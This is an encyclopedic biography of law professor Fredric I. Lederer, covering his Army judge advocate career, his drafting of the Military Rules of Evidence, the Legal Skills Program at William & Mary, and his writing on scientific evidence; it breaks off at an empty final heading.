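# Fredric I. Lederer: Army Lawyer, Law Professor and Founder of the Center for Legal and Court Technology

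## What was Fredric Lederer's training, and what did he do in the Army?

Fredric I. Lederer is an American law professor who helped write the evidence rules that US courts-martial use and later founded an experimental high-technology courtroom at William & Mary Law School in Williamsburg, Virginia. He is Chancellor Professor of Law there and directs the Center for Legal and Court Technology, which grew out of that courtroom. He came to the law school in 1980 from the Army, where he had worked as a lawyer and taught criminal law, and he remained an Army reservist until 1998.

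### Judge advocates and courts-martial

A judge advocate is a lawyer who serves as a military officer. The Army's judge advocates make up the Judge Advocate General's Corps, or JAG Corps. They advise commanders, help soldiers with personal legal matters such as a lease or a divorce, and prosecute and defend criminal cases. Despite their title, only some of them ever serve as judges.

A court-martial is a military criminal trial, and it differs from a civilian one most basically in who starts it. A civilian prosecutor's office brings charges before a court that already exists. During Lederer's years in uniform, a commander called the "convening authority" decided whether a case should go to trial, created the court to hear it and picked its members. The members act as jurors, but they are serving officers, sometimes joined by enlisted soldiers, and are not chosen at random. In most cases they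 could convict by a two-thirds vote, while a civilian federal jury must be unanimous. The prosecutor is called trial counsel, and the military provides a defense counsel free of charge, whatever the accused can afford. In serious cases a military judge presides and rules on the law, and the accused may ask the judge to decide the case without members. Some of the crimes, such as absence without leave, have no civilian counterpart.

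There are three levels of court-martial. In a summary court-martial, a single officer deals with minor offenses. A special court-martial handles roughly what civilians would call misdemeanors, and a general court-martial tries the most serious cases and can impose the heaviest sentences.

The underlying statute is the Uniform Code of Military Justice (UCMJ), which Congress enacted in 1950 and which took effect in 1951. Before then, the Army tried soldiers under its Articles of War and the Navy followed separate articles, and the results could differ greatly. Keeffe (1948), in *Universal Military Training with or without Reform of Courts Martial*, noted that the Army had executed over 100 men in the Second World War, while the Navy had executed nobody since 1842. Arthur John Keeffe, who had led the Navy's review of court-martial sentences, also criticized the shortage of lawyers. A 1920 statute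 had required a legally trained "law member" on every Army general court-martial, but it allowed a substitute from another branch when no judge advocate was available. By Keeffe's account, a judge advocate rarely filled that seat during the war.

The President issues the Manual for Courts-Martial, which ranks below the UCMJ. Lederer explained in the Military Law Review (1990), the journal of the Army's school for judge advocates, that the Manual has the force of law and that only the Constitution, treaties and federal statutes override it. The Manual contains much of the detail of military trials, so changing it can affect every court-martial without a vote in Congress.

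The office of military judge was new when Lederer entered the Army. According to Major General Michael Nardotti, a later head of the JAG Corps, the Military Justice Act of 1968 created an independent judiciary and turned the old "law officers" into military judges (Nardotti, 1996, *The Twenty Fifth Annual Kenneth J. Hodson Lecture*).

Courts-martial have moved closer to civilian practice since Lederer worked in them. NDU Press (2019), the National Defense University's publisher, called the changes Congress passed in late 2016 the most sweeping in 30 years. Since the end of 2023, independent military prosecutors, rather than commanders, have decided whether to try murder, sexual assault and certain other serious crimes. In *Ortiz v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court described a service member's procedural protections as "virtually the same" as those in a civilian criminal case. The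 U.S. Court of Appeals for the Armed Forces, the civilian court at the top of the military appeals system, has used that passage in a presentation, cautioning that it fits general and special courts-martial but leaves open how far it applies to summary ones.

### From Polytechnic to the JAG School

Lederer earned a B.S. in 1968 from the Polytechnic Institute of New York, according to his author's note in the Military Law Review (1976). Later biographies call it Polytechnic University, a subsequent name for the same Brooklyn engineering school, which is now part of New York University. None of his biographies mentions what he studied there.

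The best guide to Lederer's Army career is the author's note to his 1990 article in the Military Law Review, which covers it post by post. The journal asked contributors for their own biographical data, so the note is in effect his own account. He received his commission in 1968 and then attended Columbia University School of Law as an "excess leave officer". Excess leave is leave beyond what an officer has earned, normally unpaid, and the Army used it to let young officers study law at their own expense.

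While still a law student, Lederer served as both trial counsel (the prosecutor) and defense counsel at Fort Dix, an Army post in New Jersey. He presumably appeared in the lesser courts-martial, since the UCMJ required fully qualified lawyers for both sides in general courts-martial but had looser requirements for the others.

At Columbia, Lederer was on the board of editors of the *Columbia Law Review*, the law school's student-edited journal, and won the Dawson prize, according to *Meet the team*, the staff page of his own Center for Legal & Court Technology. The prize paid for study with judges at all three levels of the federal courts: the district courts that hold trials, the courts of appeals and the Supreme Court. At the Supreme Court he studied with Justice John Marshall Harlan, who had dissented in 1966 from *Miranda v. Arizona*, the decision that requires police to warn suspects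 in custody of their rights. Lederer spent a good part of the next decade writing about such warnings.

He received his J.D., the basic American law degree, in 1971, and then clerked for Frederick van Pelt Bryan, a federal trial judge in Manhattan. Law clerks do research for a judge and help draft opinions, usually for a year or two. Bryan was very probably the Frederick P. Bryan who, according to Keeffe, became chairman of a New York City bar committee on military justice in May 1947. No source says this outright, but Lederer's William & Mary Law School faculty page, *Fredric I. Lederer*, calls the judge "Frederick P. Bryan", and the dates fit. According to the Federal Judicial Center's *Bryan, Frederick van Pelt*, the judge served in the Army from 1942 to 1946 and then practiced law in New York City until he joined the bench in 1956.

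In early 1948 the committee urged Congress to transfer three powers from commanders to an independent Judge Advocate General's department: appointing courts, assigning defense counsel and reviewing sentences. The city bar association backed the report by 130 votes to 48, over the opposition of a former Secretary of War. Lederer later took up a related question in *Needed* (Lederer and Hundley, 1994), which called for an independent military judiciary. It is unclear whether the clerkship had anything to do with that.

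After the clerkship the Army sent him to Fort Gordon, Georgia, as trial counsel and "Courts and Boards Officer". An officer with that title manages courts-martial and the administrative boards that decide matters such as whether to discharge a soldier. The 1990 note has no dates for Fort Gordon. According to the note, Lederer spent the next four years on the criminal law faculty of the Judge Advocate General's School in Charlottesville, Virginia, where the Army trains its lawyers. He left for Germany in 1977, so he must have started teaching in about 1973 and cannot have been at Fort Gordon for much more than a year. His first articles, also from 1973, concern marijuana detection dogs and whether a court-martial may hear evidence that a dog has found.

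Lederer was a captain at the School in August 1975, according to the byline of *Doing Away With the Exclusionary Rule*, an article he wrote with Major Francis Gilligan. The article argued against the rule that keeps illegally seized evidence out of a trial. Military courts had followed that rule since 1922, and the two instructors believed that the armed forces could find a substitute that protected citizens' rights without punishing an honest or merely careless military policeman. Gilligan and Lederer continued to write together for more than forty years.

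While teaching, Lederer earned an LL.M., a one-year advanced law degree, from the University of Virginia, also in Charlottesville, in 1976. He also lectured in law there. A paper for the degree became his long 1976 article in the Military Law Review, "Rights Warnings in the Armed Services". The article starts from the fact that the military required a warning like *Miranda*'s before civilian law did. The Army had been required since 1948 to tell suspects that they need not make a statement, and the other services since 1951, under Article 31 of the UCMJ. Civilian police had no such nationwide duty until 1966.

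Lederer attributed the difference to rank. Soldiers must obey orders, and a question from a superior can feel like an order. After the war, investigators of military justice worried that officers and sergeants could make subordinates incriminate themselves, and Congress responded with a law in 1948. In Lederer's reading, the law did three new things: it put into statute the old judge-made rule that a court may not hear a coerced confession, created the first warning requirement in any federal statute, and made coercing a statement a crime that a court-martial could punish.

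He also went through the papers of Edmund Morgan, the Harvard professor who led the drafting of the UCMJ, to find out what the drafters had meant by the exact wording of Article 31. The military's highest court had held that Article 31 protects more than the Fifth Amendment does, partly because the two are worded differently, but Lederer found little evidence that the drafters had chosen all of that wording for a particular purpose. This careful research was good preparation for drafting rules on confessions, which he would soon do himself.

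### Germany, the working group and the end of active duty

In 1977 he left for Germany on a Fulbright-Hays fellowship, a US government grant for research abroad. He spent the year at the Max Planck Institute for Foreign and International Criminal Law in Freiburg, studying how European countries handle civilian and military crime. He was still an Army officer, on extended leave, and a candidate at Virginia for the S.J.D., a research doctorate in law. His page at William & Mary Law School lists no degree above the LL.M., so he seems never to have finished the doctorate. *About Fredric I. Lederer*, a profile on bepress, a repository for academic work, also lists an unexplained "NDG" from the University of Exeter in England under education, but his other biographies don't mention it.

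In his last active-duty post, from 1978 to 1980, Lederer was the Army's member of the working group of the Joint Service Committee on Military Justice, the body through which the armed services prepare changes to court-martial law. There he became the primary co-author of the Military Rules of Evidence. In 1980 he resigned his Regular Army commission and joined the William & Mary faculty.

William & Mary Law School's *Professor Fredric I. Lederer Delivers Tenth George S. Prugh Lecture*, a news item about a talk he gave at the JAG School, puts his active duty at 12 years. That is correct counting from his commission in 1968, but it includes three years as a law student and the clerkship. If the clerkship lasted the usual year, he worked full-time as a judge advocate for about eight years, or about seven without the year in Freiburg. He spent more than half of those seven years teaching, and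 was a prosecutor at Fort Gordon for a fairly short time near the beginning.

### The reserve years

Lederer became a military judge only after he had resigned his regular commission, according to the 1990 note in the Military Law Review. He sat at Fort Eustis, an Army post in Newport News, Virginia, a short drive from the law school, until 1987, while he was a reservist whose main job was teaching law. The short biography from the Center for Legal & Court Technology could suggest that he was a judge on active duty, because it says his active duty lasted until 1980 and adds in the next sentence that he "has served as prosecutor, defense counsel, and trial judge".

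He served there as an "Individual Mobilization Augmentee". Most reservists belong to a reserve unit and train with it. An augmentee instead holds a particular position in an active unit, works in it for a few weeks a year, and would fill it full-time if the Army mobilized. Lederer therefore presided over real courts-martial at an active post, but only part-time during those seven years. None of his biographies names a case that he prosecuted, defended or judged, or gives the number of cases.

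In 1987 he moved, again as an augmentee, to the post of deputy commandant of the Judge Advocate General's School, where he had taught as a captain. He was a lieutenant colonel when his article on the evidence rules appeared in 1990. He retired from the reserves as a colonel in 1998, according to William & Mary Law School, thirty years after his commission.

In 2015 the Judge Advocates Foundation gave Lederer its highest honor, the Chief Justice John Marshall Life Achievement Award. The Judge Advocates Association lists him as a recipient, with his first name misspelled and his service given as both regular Army and Army Reserve.

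## What did Lederer contribute to the law of courts-martial?

Lederer's main contribution was helping to draft the Military Rules of Evidence, the part of the Manual for Courts-Martial that governs what evidence a court-martial may consider. He represented the Army in the small drafting group, and the rules took effect on September 1, 1980. He later co-wrote a treatise on court-martial procedure, called for a more independent military judiciary and sat on the committee that oversaw the Uniform Code of Military Justice.

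### How the rules came about

Before 1980 the Manual covered evidence like a textbook. It mixed rules with summaries of decisions by the Court of Military Appeals, as the military's highest court was then called, and lawyers often couldn't tell which passages had the force of law. Civilian federal courts got a code in 1975, when the Federal Rules of Evidence took effect. That year Colonel Wayne Alley, chief of the Army's Criminal Law Division, proposed that the military adopt the new rules as far as practicable.

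Most of the drafting history comes from Lederer's 1990 article in the Military Law Review. He warned readers that most of the detailed records were no longer reasonably available, that he was writing largely from memory and that he knew the Army's side best. Parts of his account are more reliable because he quoted memos he had written at the time. He credited Alley with starting the project and called him the "father" of the rules.

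Alley's proposal made no progress for more than two years. He chaired the Joint Service Committee on Military Justice, which worked by consensus, and the Navy opposed the proposal. One Navy lawyer argued in 1975 that the Manual's existing rules were good enough, that new ones would cause a lot of litigation and that every judge advocate would need retraining. The deadlock ended in late 1977, when Deanne Siemer, the Defense Department's general counsel, became interested in military justice. Alley suggested the evidence rules as a project that the services could finish in a year, and she made it a department requirement.

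Drafting began in early 1978. The seven-member working group had one member each from the Army, Navy, Air Force, Coast Guard and Siemer's office, and two from the staff of the Court of Military Appeals. Lederer, by then a major, replaced another Army officer in about August. He believed the group had started slowly because nobody had told it how far it could depart from the federal text, and every member wanted to rewrite at least one federal rule. Alley then told the group to copy each federal rule word for word, changing only the terms that military procedure required it to change, unless the rule would be unworkable in the armed forces.

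The test soon caused an argument over Rule 201, which lets a judge accept certain facts without proof. The federal version covers only "adjudicative" facts, meaning facts about the particular case, and excludes the general facts that courts use when deciding what the law should be. Commander Jim Pinnell, the Navy's member, found the distinction unintelligible and wanted to drop it. Lederer privately agreed, according to his memo of September 1, 1978, but thought the project was too far along to reopen the question. If the group had improved one clumsy federal rule, it would have had little reason not to improve the others. The group kept the federal wording.

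Each member drafted particular rules and the group then debated them, often at the Court of Military Appeals, where phone calls didn't interrupt them. Pinnell regularly briefed the Navy's senior lawyers, while Lederer had more freedom than any other service's representative. His superior told him only to leave Rule 615 alone and to write an exception to the hearsay rule for laboratory reports. Hearsay is a statement made outside the trial and offered to prove what it asserts, and courts normally exclude it. The services had many drug cases and did not want to lose the reports as evidence. Lederer wrote the exception but doubted that the reports were reliable enough, given the accused's constitutional right to confront witnesses. In 2009, in *Melendez-Diaz v. Massachusetts*, the Supreme Court held that prosecutors generally can't use a laboratory's certificate in place of the analyst's testimony.

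In May 1979 the Navy officer who then chaired the Joint Service Committee circulated five pages of questions that put the whole year's work in doubt. Albert Fletcher, the chief judge of the Court of Military Appeals, came to a working group meeting to object to what he saw as an attempt to "scuttle" the project. The project survived, and Siemer sent the final draft to the White House budget office that September. President Carter issued the rules on March 12, 1980, in Executive Order 12198.

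Rule 1102 was meant to stop the two systems from diverging again. It automatically applies amendments to the Federal Rules to courts-martial after a waiting period, originally six months, unless the President decides otherwise.

### Who wrote what

William & Mary Law School describes Lederer as primary co-author of the rules as a whole, principal author of Rules 301–316, on confessions and searches, and author of the Analysis, the official commentary on where each rule came from and what it changed. His 1990 article is consistent with that, though in it he gives a good deal of credit to others. Andrew Effron, who represented Siemer's office and later became chief judge of the military's highest court, drafted the rules on privileged communications and eyewitness identification. Lederer thought he had probably written the first draft of one unusual privilege rule, which keeps a confidential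 telephone call privileged even if someone predictably overhears it, as military communications monitors might.

He was frank about his mistakes. The worst concerned Article 32 hearings, the preliminary hearings that precede a general court-martial. If a witness testifies at an earlier hearing but is unavailable for trial, the federal rule admits that testimony only if the party it now hurts had a "similar motive" to question the witness the first time. Lederer added a sentence to the military rule admitting verbatim records of Article 32 testimony, and he meant it to apply independently of that requirement. When the Marine Corps questioned the wording, he was busy with other things, so he persuaded the Joint Service Committee to clarify it in the Analysis.

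The issue then went to the Code Committee, made up of the services' top lawyers and the judges of the Court of Military Appeals. The committee decided that the "similar motive" test should apply after all, but it also left the text unchanged. In *United States v. Conner* (1989), the same court held that testimony passes the test if the defense had an unrestricted chance to cross-examine, even if it never used that chance. Lederer thought this made the requirement meaningless and that a minor redraft would have prevented the problem.

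Lederer also changed his mind about admitting evidence that the alleged victim of a sexual offense had complained promptly. The services wanted to keep admitting it, but Siemer overruled them. Lederer had favored the rule, but by 1990 he considered it unjustified because courts did not treat a robbery victim's prompt complaint the same way.

The author's note to the 1990 article also names him as co-drafter of a revision to articles 2 and 3 of the UCMJ. Article 2 defines who is subject to military law. In *United States v. Russo* (1975), the Court of Military Appeals had held that a recruiter's misconduct could void an enlistment and so remove the power to try the soldier. A 1979 statute largely closed that gap. Someone who joins voluntarily, meets the age and mental standards, takes military pay and performs military duties is now subject to the UCMJ even if the enlistment was defective.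 Article 3 deals with trying people for offenses committed before they left the service. Congress seems not to have changed it in 1979, so that half of the revision may not have become law then.

### Confessions and searches

Rules 301–316, Lederer's share, are the most original part of the code. There are twelve of them, because the numbering skips from 306 to 311. The Federal Rules have no equivalent, and their corresponding section covers presumptions, the conclusions that a court must draw from certain facts unless someone rebuts them. Lederer knew of no other American jurisdiction that had codified the law of interrogation, search and seizure.

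The drafters wrote the rules because people without legal training made many of the decisions. A ship's legal officer, for example, might be a non-lawyer with no attorney or law library at hand, and still have to know whether it was lawful to search a sailor's locker. Lederer therefore wrote detailed, binding rules for procedures and anything else that non-lawyers had to handle. He let the courts decide questions that mattered only to lawyers. Where the law was unsettled, he omitted the point, borrowed the Supreme Court's words or codified only the part that was clear. Rule 305, for instance, required questioning to stop at once when a suspect asked for a lawyer, but did not cover whether it could resume later. The Supreme Court took up that question in *Edwards v. Arizona* in 1981.

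Rule 313(b), for example, covers inspections. Commanders have always inspected barracks, and in the 1970s they did so amid a worldwide drug problem. The Court of Military Appeals was hostile to prosecutions based on such inspections. The drafters believed that some commanders were lying under oath, claiming to have made a routine health and welfare inspection when they had really been looking for drugs. The new rule openly allowed inspections for drugs and illegal weapons that would harm a unit's fitness or discipline, but not an inspection used as a pretext for searching a particular person.

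In 1990, Lederer thought the military could probably go further with inspections, since there was a reasonable argument that they are not "searches" under the Fourth Amendment. He doubted that doing so would be wise, because it might hurt morale.

The Air Force opposed most of the search rules, and in August 1979 it formally refused to agree to them. It predicted that the Court of Military Appeals would strike down provisions that conflicted with the court's constitutional rulings. It also argued that search law was changing quickly, and that a written code could leave the military with tighter limits than the Supreme Court required. Lederer and Pinnell then toured the world teaching the rules to the other services. Only one Air Force installation, in Colorado Springs, took part. Lederer suspected that this was connected to the Air Force's opposition, but he had no proof.

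The Air Force's prediction about the Court of Military Appeals was mostly wrong. By 1990 the court had invalidated only one provision of these rules, the one that let commanders delegate the power to authorize searches. The worry about the Supreme Court was better founded. In *United States v. Leon* (1984), the Court created the "good-faith exception," under which evidence is usually admissible if the police reasonably relied on a warrant that later turns out to be invalid. The Military Rules had no such exception until a 1986 amendment added one.

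Some military judges followed new Supreme Court rulings before the Military Rules were amended. In *United States v. Tipton* (1983), the Court of Military Appeals applied the Supreme Court's new, looser test for judging an informant's tip, although the Military Rules still contained the old one. The opinion did not mention the rules. Two years later the Navy–Marine Corps appeals court suggested, in a passage that did not decide the case, that the drafters must have meant the rules based on the Constitution to change as its interpretation changed.

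Lederer was furious about *Tipton*. In 1984 Robinson Everett, who had succeeded Fletcher as chief judge, invited him to speak at a conference on military law, and Lederer told the audience that the decision showed the court to be either incompetent or lawless. He also rejected the Navy–Marine Corps court's theory, arguing that the drafters had wanted certainty and that the President could always amend the rules. The judges had a practical point, because an outdated rule can let a defendant exclude evidence that any civilian court would hear. But the Manual has the force of law, and the amendment process was working, as the President adopted the looser test for informants within about a year of *Tipton*.

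As a part-time reserve judge, Lederer applied the same standard to himself. In one of his first cases after the rules took effect, he followed the text of the eyewitness rule even though the Analysis, which he had written, suggested otherwise.

In the introduction to the same 1990 issue of the Military Law Review, Everett acknowledged that conflicts with Supreme Court decisions had developed, but after ten years he agreed with the drafters that it had been "imperative" to write these rules down. He suggested that the people who revise the Federal Rules consider covering some of the same subjects. This was strong support, since Everett headed the court that Lederer criticized a few pages later. Everett also thought the military's rape shield rule, which limits evidence about a victim's sexual history, was much better drafted than the federal original. Lederer considered the federal rule unnecessary,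 and the group adopted it only because Siemer insisted.

### The case against the exclusionary rule

Shortly before he helped write these rules, Lederer argued for abolishing the main remedy they enforce, the exclusionary rule, which is now in Rule 311. He and Francis Gilligan published an article against it in 1975 and then proposed a replacement. *Let's Do Away With the Exclusionary Rule* (Gilligan and Lederer, 1976) suggested a review board, at least for military installations, that would write model rules for searches and investigate complaints. Gilligan and Lederer reasoned that the board would be an effective remedy for illegal searches, so courts would no longer need to exclude the evidence. The last version of the proposal was a 22-page law review article, *Replacing the Exclusionary Rule with Administrative Rulemaking* (Gilligan and Lederer, 1977).

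The Military Rules gave them half of what they wanted. The armed forces got detailed search rules, written in advance for the people who carry out searches, but they got no review board and kept the exclusionary rule.

### Independence for military judges

In 1994 Lederer and Hundley proposed amending the UCMJ to create an independent military judiciary. Unlike federal trial judges, who keep their posts for life, military judges at the time had no fixed terms, and the Judge Advocate General of their service could move them to another job at any point. Their promotions also depended on performance reports written by senior officers. A judge who often ruled against the government might therefore suffer professionally, or the accused might reasonably think so. The UCMJ offered some protection by barring the commander who convened a court-martial from rating the judge's work in it.

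Two decisions that year rejected constitutional challenges to the system. In *Weiss v. United States*, two Marines who had pleaded guilty at courts-martial argued that due process required fixed terms for their judges. The Supreme Court disagreed, reasoning that fixed terms had never been part of the military tradition and that existing law protected judges well enough from commanders. In *United States v. Mitchell*, the Court of Military Appeals upheld the Navy's practice of having its senior lawyers write the fitness reports of appellate judges.

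These decisions settled what the Constitution requires but not whether the arrangement was a good one, so reform had to come from Congress or the services. The Army gave its judges three-year terms by regulation in 1999. The Military Justice Act of 2016 requires the services to assign judges for minimum periods, with exceptions, and the President's rules set the usual minimum at three years. Military judges are now harder to remove, but they are still much less independent than federal judges with life tenure. They depend on other officers for their evaluations and promotions, and many return to ordinary legal work after a tour on the bench.

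The Act also gave judges more to do. Before it, they had no power over a case until a commander referred it to trial. They can now act earlier, for example on requests for investigative subpoenas and wiretaps, as Lawfare explained. The Act also raised the vote needed for conviction in most cases from two-thirds of the members to three-quarters. It grew out of a Defense Department review that, according to the Federal Bar Association (2016), proposed 37 additions to the UCMJ and significant amendments to 68 existing provisions. Schlueter (2017), in *Reforming Military Justice*, called the result a "sea change". Hansen (2018), in *The Evolution of Military Justice Continues*, was more measured, writing that Congress had borrowed many civilian procedures and recognized the judge's growing importance, but that military justice remained a separate system.

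Congress has since opened another route to the Supreme Court. A 2023 law lets service members ask the justices to hear a case even if the military's highest court has declined to review it, according to the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Armed Forces.

In *From Rome to the Military Justice Acts of 2016 and beyond*, Lederer (2017) treated the 2016 legislation as part of the "continuing civilianization" of military criminal law. Scholars have long used "civilianization" to mean the gradual adoption of civilian procedure by military courts. The term also describes much of Lederer's own work, since Alley's instructions in 1978 were to depart from the civilian rules only when the military could not work with them.

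### The treatise and the Code Committee

Gilligan and Lederer's *Court-Martial Procedure* is a two-volume treatise on how military trials work. It first appeared in 1991 and reached its fifth edition in 2020, after the 2016 Act took effect. An earlier long article, *The Procurement and Presentation of Evidence in Courts-Martial* (Lederer and Gilligan, 1983), examines how each side obtains witnesses and evidence, and how the Sixth Amendment rights to summon and confront witnesses affect what a court-martial may hear.

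From 1996 to 1999 Lederer sat on the Code Committee, which Congress had created to review how the UCMJ was working. The committee had overridden him on Article 32 testimony in 1979. The Secretary of Defense appointed him as one of two public members, who served alongside the services' top lawyers and the judges of the military's highest court. He also co-chaired the committee's technology subcommittee. The 2016 Act replaced the committee with a Military Justice Review Panel.

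## What has Lederer taught and written at William and Mary since 1980?

Lederer joined the faculty in 1980, the year the law school moved into a new building with its own courtroom. According to *Fred Lederer Brings Innovation, Technology to Courtroom and Classroom*, a William & Mary Law School profile from about 2010, he said one of the main reasons the school hired him was to create a trial advocacy program that would use the new room. Trial advocacy is the practical work of questioning witnesses, getting exhibits admitted and arguing to a jury. The courtroom had small televisions for the jurors and a camera to show them evidence, which Lederer called a "1980 high tech wonder". He traced his interest in technology to science fiction and to his terrible handwriting, which had made him learn to type in elementary school.

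He later taught technology-augmented trial practice in the same courtroom, which received newer equipment from 1993 on. He also lists evidence, criminal procedure, military law and electronic discovery (the exchange of digital records before trial) among his teaching interests. By 1994 he was Chancellor Professor, one of the university's distinguished professorships, though none of his biographies includes the date he received the title.

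Erin McNeill, a 2009 graduate who worked at his center as a student, said his greatest strength was finding wider uses for tools such as online learning. She also said his example there made her better at managing a litigation team.

### The Legal Skills Program

Lederer's largest teaching project was the Legal Skills Program, which began with the class that entered in 1988. Every student spent two years in a simulated law firm, representing simulated clients. The Center for Legal & Court Technology calls Lederer "one of the founders" and does not name the others. The faculty hired James Moliterno to help launch the program, and he became its director.

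When Moliterno left for another law school in 2009, Lederer spoke at his farewell reception. William & Mary Law School's *Law School Celebrates Professor Jim Moliterno's Contributions* reports that Lederer recalled more than a few people at the school thinking the program a "wild gamble". He said Moliterno had made ethics a core part of it and "put flesh on the bones of a program that was only a dream." So it seems that Lederer and some of his colleagues had the idea before Moliterno arrived, and that Moliterno did most of the work of turning it into a course. The interim dean, Lynda Butler, gave Moliterno even more credit, saying he "gave birth to" the program.

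*Professional Preparedness* (Moliterno, 1996) describes how the firms worked. The school divided each entering class into twelve offices of about sixteen students, called "associates". Each office had a faculty member as senior partner and a third-year student as junior partner, and its associates worked in groups of four and teams of two. Other students usually played the clients, and some reported feeling helpless when their lawyers served them badly.

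Each associate had four clients over the two years:

- Client A was a businessperson who wanted to settle a dispute by negotiation. The case lasted one semester and taught interviewing, bargaining and drafting.
- Client B had a civil lawsuit, for example over a dismissal from a job or fraud in a house sale. Students interviewed the client in October of their first year, then researched the claims, filed the pleadings, exchanged evidence with the other side, tried the case and argued an appeal at the end of their second year.
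- Client C was involved in a criminal case, which ran for a semester and a half.
- Client E brought an emergency with an ethical problem built into it, and often a complicated statute to work through as well. A client whom the state had refused welfare was one example.

The program once had a Client D, in a divorce mediation, but dropped the exercise because the role players couldn't portray quarreling spouses convincingly.

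The long cases were meant to make it harder for students to treat ethics as a separate subject. A student who handled a client badly in the first year still had to work with that client in the second. The program was also the school's required ethics course, and it had its own disciplinary process for breaches of the professional rules. It had four reports of misconduct in its first seven years, and one ended in a public reprimand.

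The program replaced the school's research and writing course, its ethics course and its electives in negotiation, interviewing and basic trial practice. Moliterno estimated that it cost about as much as the courses it replaced. Trial Advocacy remained a separate elective. William & Mary's clinics, in which students represent real clients, were less extensive than those at all three comparable law schools that Moliterno studied.

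Moliterno surveyed about 955 recent graduates of the four schools in 1995 and received 404 completed surveys. On a five-point scale, graduates of the Legal Skills Program rated their preparation for ethical issues at 4.05 on average, against 3.61 for graduates of the other schools. An earlier survey of William & Mary alumni covered people who graduated before and after the program began. The average rating for trial practice rose from 3.10 to 3.41, while the rating for appellate practice fell from 3.56 to 3.42.

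Moliterno was evaluating a program he ran, though he had an outside institute mail the 1995 survey so that graduates wouldn't know of his connection. The ratings also measure how well prepared lawyers felt, which may differ from how well they practiced. His exam results are better evidence. Each year the program's ethics exam included twelve questions that the last class in the old ethics course had answered, and each year the skills students as a group scored 10 to 14 percent higher than that class. Students might eventually have learned which questions were repeated, but the first class through the program also did better.

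The American Bar Association gave the program its first E. Smythe Gambrell award for professionalism. William & Mary Law School's *Gambrell Legal Skills Award* dates the award to 1992, while other accounts say 1991. The school used the prize money to endow awards for the top student in each simulated firm.

Lederer was directing the Legal Skills Program by 2012, when he thanked a law firm for sponsoring writing prizes (William & Mary Law School, *Kaufman & Canoles Awards Recognize First-Year Students for Legal Writing*). The program has probably ended in its original form, since the law school's *Awards Ceremony Celebrates the Class of 2017's Achievements and Contributions* (2017) refers instead to a "Legal Practice Program", and Lederer's center now describes the Legal Skills Program in the past tense.

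### Scientific evidence and the *Frye* test

Before he turned to courtroom technology, Lederer's main subject outside military law was evidence. In the mid-1980s he worked on when courts should admit scientific evidence. The leading case was *Frye v. United States* (1923), in which the federal appeals court in Washington refused to let a murder defendant use an early lie detector test based on blood pressure. The court held that a scientific technique must have gained "general acceptance in the particular field in which it belongs." This test, set out in a 669-word opinion, "held sway for seven decades", as the historian Jill Lepore wrote in the Yale Law Journal.

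The *Frye* test relies on the judgment of the scientists who use a technique, who usually know more about it than judges and jurors do. It can also keep an impressive but unproven method away from a jury. But the result depends heavily on how a judge defines the field. If only polygraph examiners count, for example, the polygraph will look much better accepted than if psychologists count as well. A sound new technique may also have to wait years for acceptance, while an old one can stay in use because its practitioners have never tested it properly. Paul Giannelli, who wrote a textbook on criminal evidence with Lederer, concluded in 1980 that the test had "proved unworkable."

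The Federal Rules of Evidence added to the confusion. Rule 702 allowed expert testimony that would help the jury, but neither the rule nor its drafting history mentioned *Frye*. Courts disagreed about whether this omission meant that the *Frye* test still applied.

Lederer wrote the introduction to a 1984 issue of the *William & Mary Law Review* on scientific evidence. The contents page, William & Mary Law Review's *Volume 25 (1983-1984), Issue 4 (1984)* (1984), lists an article by Andre Moenssens proposing an alternative to *Frye* and one by Edward Imwinkelried on whether the judge or the jury should decide the preliminary facts on which admissibility depends. It also lists a student note on whether judges are capable of handling scientific evidence.

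Two years later Lederer published his own answer, "Resolving the Frye Dilemma - A Reliability Approach", in the law and science journal *Jurimetrics*. The piece, at most a dozen pages long, appeared in a set of proposals for a model rule on scientific evidence. As its title indicates, he favored an approach based on reliability. Under such a test, the judge asks whether a technique can be trusted to give correct results. Wide acceptance among scientists is a reason to think it can, but a technique can be reliable without it.

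Courts were also moving away from *Frye*. In *United States v. Downing* (1985), a federal appeals court in Philadelphia had already replaced it with an inquiry that included reliability and the danger of misleading the jury. In *United States v. Gipson* (1987), the Court of Military Appeals held that *Frye* was no longer the controlling test under the Military Rules of Evidence and that an accused soldier should have a chance to show that his polygraph evidence was admissible. The President banned polygraph evidence from courts-martial in 1991.

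In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), two families claimed that a drug for morning sickness had caused birth defects. The lower courts excluded their experts for using methods that were not generally accepted, but the Supreme Court decided that the Federal Rules had superseded *Frye*. Federal judges must now find scientific testimony relevant and reliable before a jury can hear it, as Harvard's *The Judicial Gatekeeping Project* explains.

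The Court suggested several factors for judges to consider, according to a summary by the Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank. They include whether the theory can be tested and has been, whether it has gone through peer review, the technique's known or potential error rate, and whether there are standards for applying it. General acceptance, which was the whole *Frye* test, became one more factor. The judge is supposed to examine the expert's methods and leave the conclusions to the jury.

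*Daubert* adopted the basic idea that Lederer had put in his title seven years earlier, but this doesn't show that he influenced the decision. The Court relied on the text of the Federal Rules. In a footnote, Justice Harry Blackmun explained that by reliability he meant "trustworthiness", and he quoted a paper by James Starrs from the same set of 1986 proposals. Another footnote cited the whole set, including Lederer's article, among other writings on *Frye*, but the Court did not single out his proposal.

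Chief Justice William Rehnquist objected in *Daubert* that the ruling might require judges to become "amateur scientists." This is the most serious problem with any reliability test, including Lederer's. A judge with no scientific training may find it easier to learn what a field accepts than to decide whether its methods work. *Daubert* did not end the disagreement, since many states still use *Frye*.

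### Textbooks and reference works

Lederer has worked on evidence textbooks since before he came to William & Mary. *Criminal Evidence*, which he wrote with Imwinkelried, Giannelli and his Army co-author Francis Gilligan, came out in 1979. Later retitled *Courtroom Criminal Evidence*, it reached a sixth edition in 2016. He also co-wrote *A Modern Approach to Evidence* with Richard Lempert and others. *Evidence in America* is a reference work on how the states had adapted the Federal Rules. Lederer was responsible for its annual supplements on the presumption rules and on Rule 201, whose wording he had privately disliked in 1978.

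He wrote other books for students and practitioners. The first edition of *An Introduction to Law, Law Study & The Lawyer's Role*, with Moliterno, appeared in 1991, in the early years of the Legal Skills Program. *Basic Advocacy and Litigation in a Technological Age* (2017) covers trial work. His center credits him with twelve books. William & Mary Law School's list is longer, but it includes pamphlets, edited school materials and self-published texts.

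He also worked on evidence law through the American Bar Association. In 1980 he joined its criminal justice section's committee on procedure and evidence, serving at first as reporter for a subcommittee on privileges. He remained a member until 2011, with a short break.

### Teaching law to the public

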